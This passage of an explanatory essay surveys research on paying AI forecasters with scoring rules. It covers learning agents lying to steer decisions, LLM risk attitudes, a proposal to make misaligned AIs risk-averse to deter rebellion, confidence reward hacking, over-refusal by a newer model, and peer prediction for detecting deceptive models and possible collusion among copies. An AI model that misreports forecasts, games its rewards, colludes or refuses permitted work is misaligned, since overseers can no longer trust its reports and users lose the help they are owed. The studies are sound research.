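In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) trained simple learning programs with scaled pay. A principal repeatedly chose between two urns and saw only the chosen urn's type. Two thirds of the balls in an urn of the preferred type were red, compared with one third in the other type. The programs took turns, each seeing one ball from one urn and revising the forecasts. The principal chose the urn with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time.

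Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 programs all learned to make almost exactly the right forecasts. They did about as well as a single program that saw every ball, and the larger groups learned faster than that program. The tenfold weight on rare choices didn't prevent learning, although the principal lost some reward by deliberately taking the worse urn.

When the principal always took the favourite, most programs working alone learned to be honest, even though steering would have earned them more. The others learned to understate one urn after drawing a red ball from the other. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that such strategies are hard to find through small adjustments, because a lie too small to change the decision gains nothing. In groups of three, the first program overstated both urns and took most of the reward, but the other two corrected its forecasts. A language model that can plan ahead might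 find profitable lies more easily.

### Language models choosing between gambles

Language models may also pick up an attitude to risk from human writing, or from training meant to make them careful. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, a value of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly just calculate the gamble's average payoff. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

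But newer models are not risk-neutral at every level of stakes. In another test, each gamble had an equal chance of paying half its average payout or one and a half times that average. The table shows roughly how much of the average each model gave up to avoid the risk.

| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
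| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

If a model brought the same caution to a forecast scored by the quadratic rule, it would report a belief of 0.75 as about 0.71 if it gave up 5%, and as about 0.65 if it gave up 15%. Shrinking the stated payments would be a weak remedy, since cutting the stakes a millionfold reduced Claude Opus 5's premium only from 15% to 5%.

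The models' caution also depended on who would receive the tokens. Claude Opus 5 valued the first gamble at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a person. Kimi K3's valuation fell from 9.6 to 7.8, while GPT-5.6's stayed at 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues then told the models that the tokens would determine something else, such as money for a person or computing power for an AI. This produced 20 reliable changes, 18 of them towards more caution. These were hypothetical choices about gambles, and no model was reporting a forecast for pay.

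Choices between gambles may also be a poor guide to advice. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 547 people and 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and kept the 29 models that gave sufficiently competent and consistent answers. The models were slightly more risk-averse than the people and varied less. The models also gave advice on 508 real dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. A model's answers to a survey about risky activities predicted how risky its advice would be, but its choices between gambles did not. Each extra point on the survey's seven-point scale raised the chance of recommending the riskier option by about five percentage points.

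Claude Opus 5, for example, gave fairly adventurous answers to the survey but preferred a certain $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million. Many models treated small lotteries as arithmetic problems, and Fish and colleagues needed stakes of at least $1,000 to tell the models apart. A model that looks risk-neutral in a laboratory test with small stakes might still recommend safe options to the energy company.

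Some risk aversion in AI may be deliberate. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources. A system with goals its developers didn't intend might then accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of attempting a risky rebellion. The paper's main example uses exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. If such a system were paid up to $100 under a quadratic rule, it would report 0.68 for a belief of 0.75, like the human advisor with the same coefficient. With Forethought's milder example of 0.000001 per dollar, the maximum payment would have to be $1 million to distort the report as much.

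In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried to train risk aversion into four Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as if that description were always in its instructions. The training worked better on the Gemma models, but the largest Gemma model became too cautious on every test question close to the intended point of indifference. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. A developer who wanted a little risk aversion for safety could therefore get an advisor that shades its forecasts more than expected.

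### Stating confidence and declining to answer

Developers often reward a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages it to guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence as well, and combines the reward for correctness with a proper score for the confidence. With a Brier penalty, a model that states confidence q receives

y − (y − q)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This is twice the payment under the share-selling rule described earlier, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

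The reward for correctness matters because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could answer nonsense, report zero confidence and get a perfect score. This resembles the advisor's steering towards wind. Even with a reward for correctness, nonsense can still score better if the penalty is logarithmic. A model with an even chance of being right would average −0.19 for an honest answer (0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69) and zero for nonsense. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) accordingly states that the proof that the combined reward favours accurate and calibrated answers covers only a particular class of proper scoring rules. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found "confidence reward hacking" in practical datasets under some combined rewards. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) can use the logarithmic score safely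 because its model states its confidence in an answer it has already given.

Reinforcement learning of this kind maximises average reward, so it gives a model no incentive to move its stated confidence towards 50%. But when a penalty appears only in the instructions, the model has to work out how to respond to it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models from 2025 that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100, and declining scored zero. To maximise its average score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

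The models almost never declined to answer, and their stated confidence barely changed with the penalty. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then used the formula to decide, from each model's stated confidence, whether it should answer. On a very hard set of exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero for GPT-5-nano and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. The models had taken gambles that even a risk-neutral advisor would refuse, whereas a cautious human would have declined more often than the formula required.

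Newer models may instead be too cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 was more risk-averse than Opus 5 and refused very often. A high refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model is responding to the size of the penalty, since it may refuse just as often when the penalty is small.

### Rewarding models for helping to predict each other

When nobody can check a model's answers, developers can use peer prediction as a reward. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored each answer by how much it helped a small "expert" model predict the answers of other models. In theory, if all the models start from the same beliefs, honesty is then the equilibrium with the highest average score.

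Researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used to compute the scores had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers.

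Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to detect deception. Models acting as judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

Training on 120,000 pairs makes luck in any one score unimportant. Even if chance put 40% of the pairs in the wrong order, 72,000 would favour the better answer and 48,000 the worse one. A human rater paid for a single answer has no such protection. But using many pairs doesn't protect against collusion, which Qiu and colleagues leave for further research. Several copies of one model might coordinate more easily than human raters who have never met.

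### Averaging removes noise but not a shared bias

The evidence suggests that risky rewards need not burden an AI advisor as they do a human one. The developer can average over thousands of tasks, subtract a constant and rescale the rewards, and the model can't refuse the job. With 10,000 simulated decisions, even an option chosen 1% of the time produces about 100 scored forecasts. Noisy rewards require more computing time and data, but the developer doesn't have to pay a risk premium. However, the energy company can't build thousands of real plants, so it has to train the model on simulated or past decisions and hope that the model stays honest when it advises on a new plant.

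The opposing argument is that a learned attitude to risk affects every task in the same direction. If every copy of a model reports 0.71 when the evidence implies 0.75, collecting a thousand forecasts does not reduce the bias, and the company might take the copies' agreement as confirmation. Existing tests show that some models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but they do not show that models adjust their forecasts to make their pay less risky.

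Researchers could help settle the matter by training two groups of copies of one model on the same decisions. For the first group, they would score every option. For the second, they would give each option a 1% chance of being scored and multiply the resulting scores by 100. If noise is the only problem, the second group will need more trials but eventually make the same forecasts as the first. If its forecasts stay closer to 50% than the first group's however long the training lasts, the scaled rewards have taught it caution.

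The second test would give a fully trained model evidence that implies a 75% chance, such as the contents of an urn, and vary only the payment described in its instructions. The table compares the reports of a risk-neutral model and one with Forethought's risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, assuming both treat the payments as their own.

| Stated payment | No attitude to risk | Coefficient of 0.01 per dollar |
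|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule, up to $100 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Quadratic rule, up to $1,000 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Lottery for a $1,000 prize | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The lottery is needed because people in Pittsburgh moved their reports towards the middle even when risk aversion gave them no reason to. A model that had only learned this habit from human writing might do the same under the lottery.

The same model should also face questions it may decline. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule that can award 0.15 points for a correct answer, deduct 0.85 for a wrong one and give nothing for "IDK". Under this rule, a risk-neutral model should answer when its chance of being right is above 85%. A risk-averse model with exponential utility and a coefficient of 1 per point should answer only above about 91%. The experimenter would estimate that chance from the model's accuracy on similar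 questions. A model that answers at 60% isn't accounting for the penalty, and one that declines at 95% is more cautious than either the risk-neutral or the risk-averse model described here.
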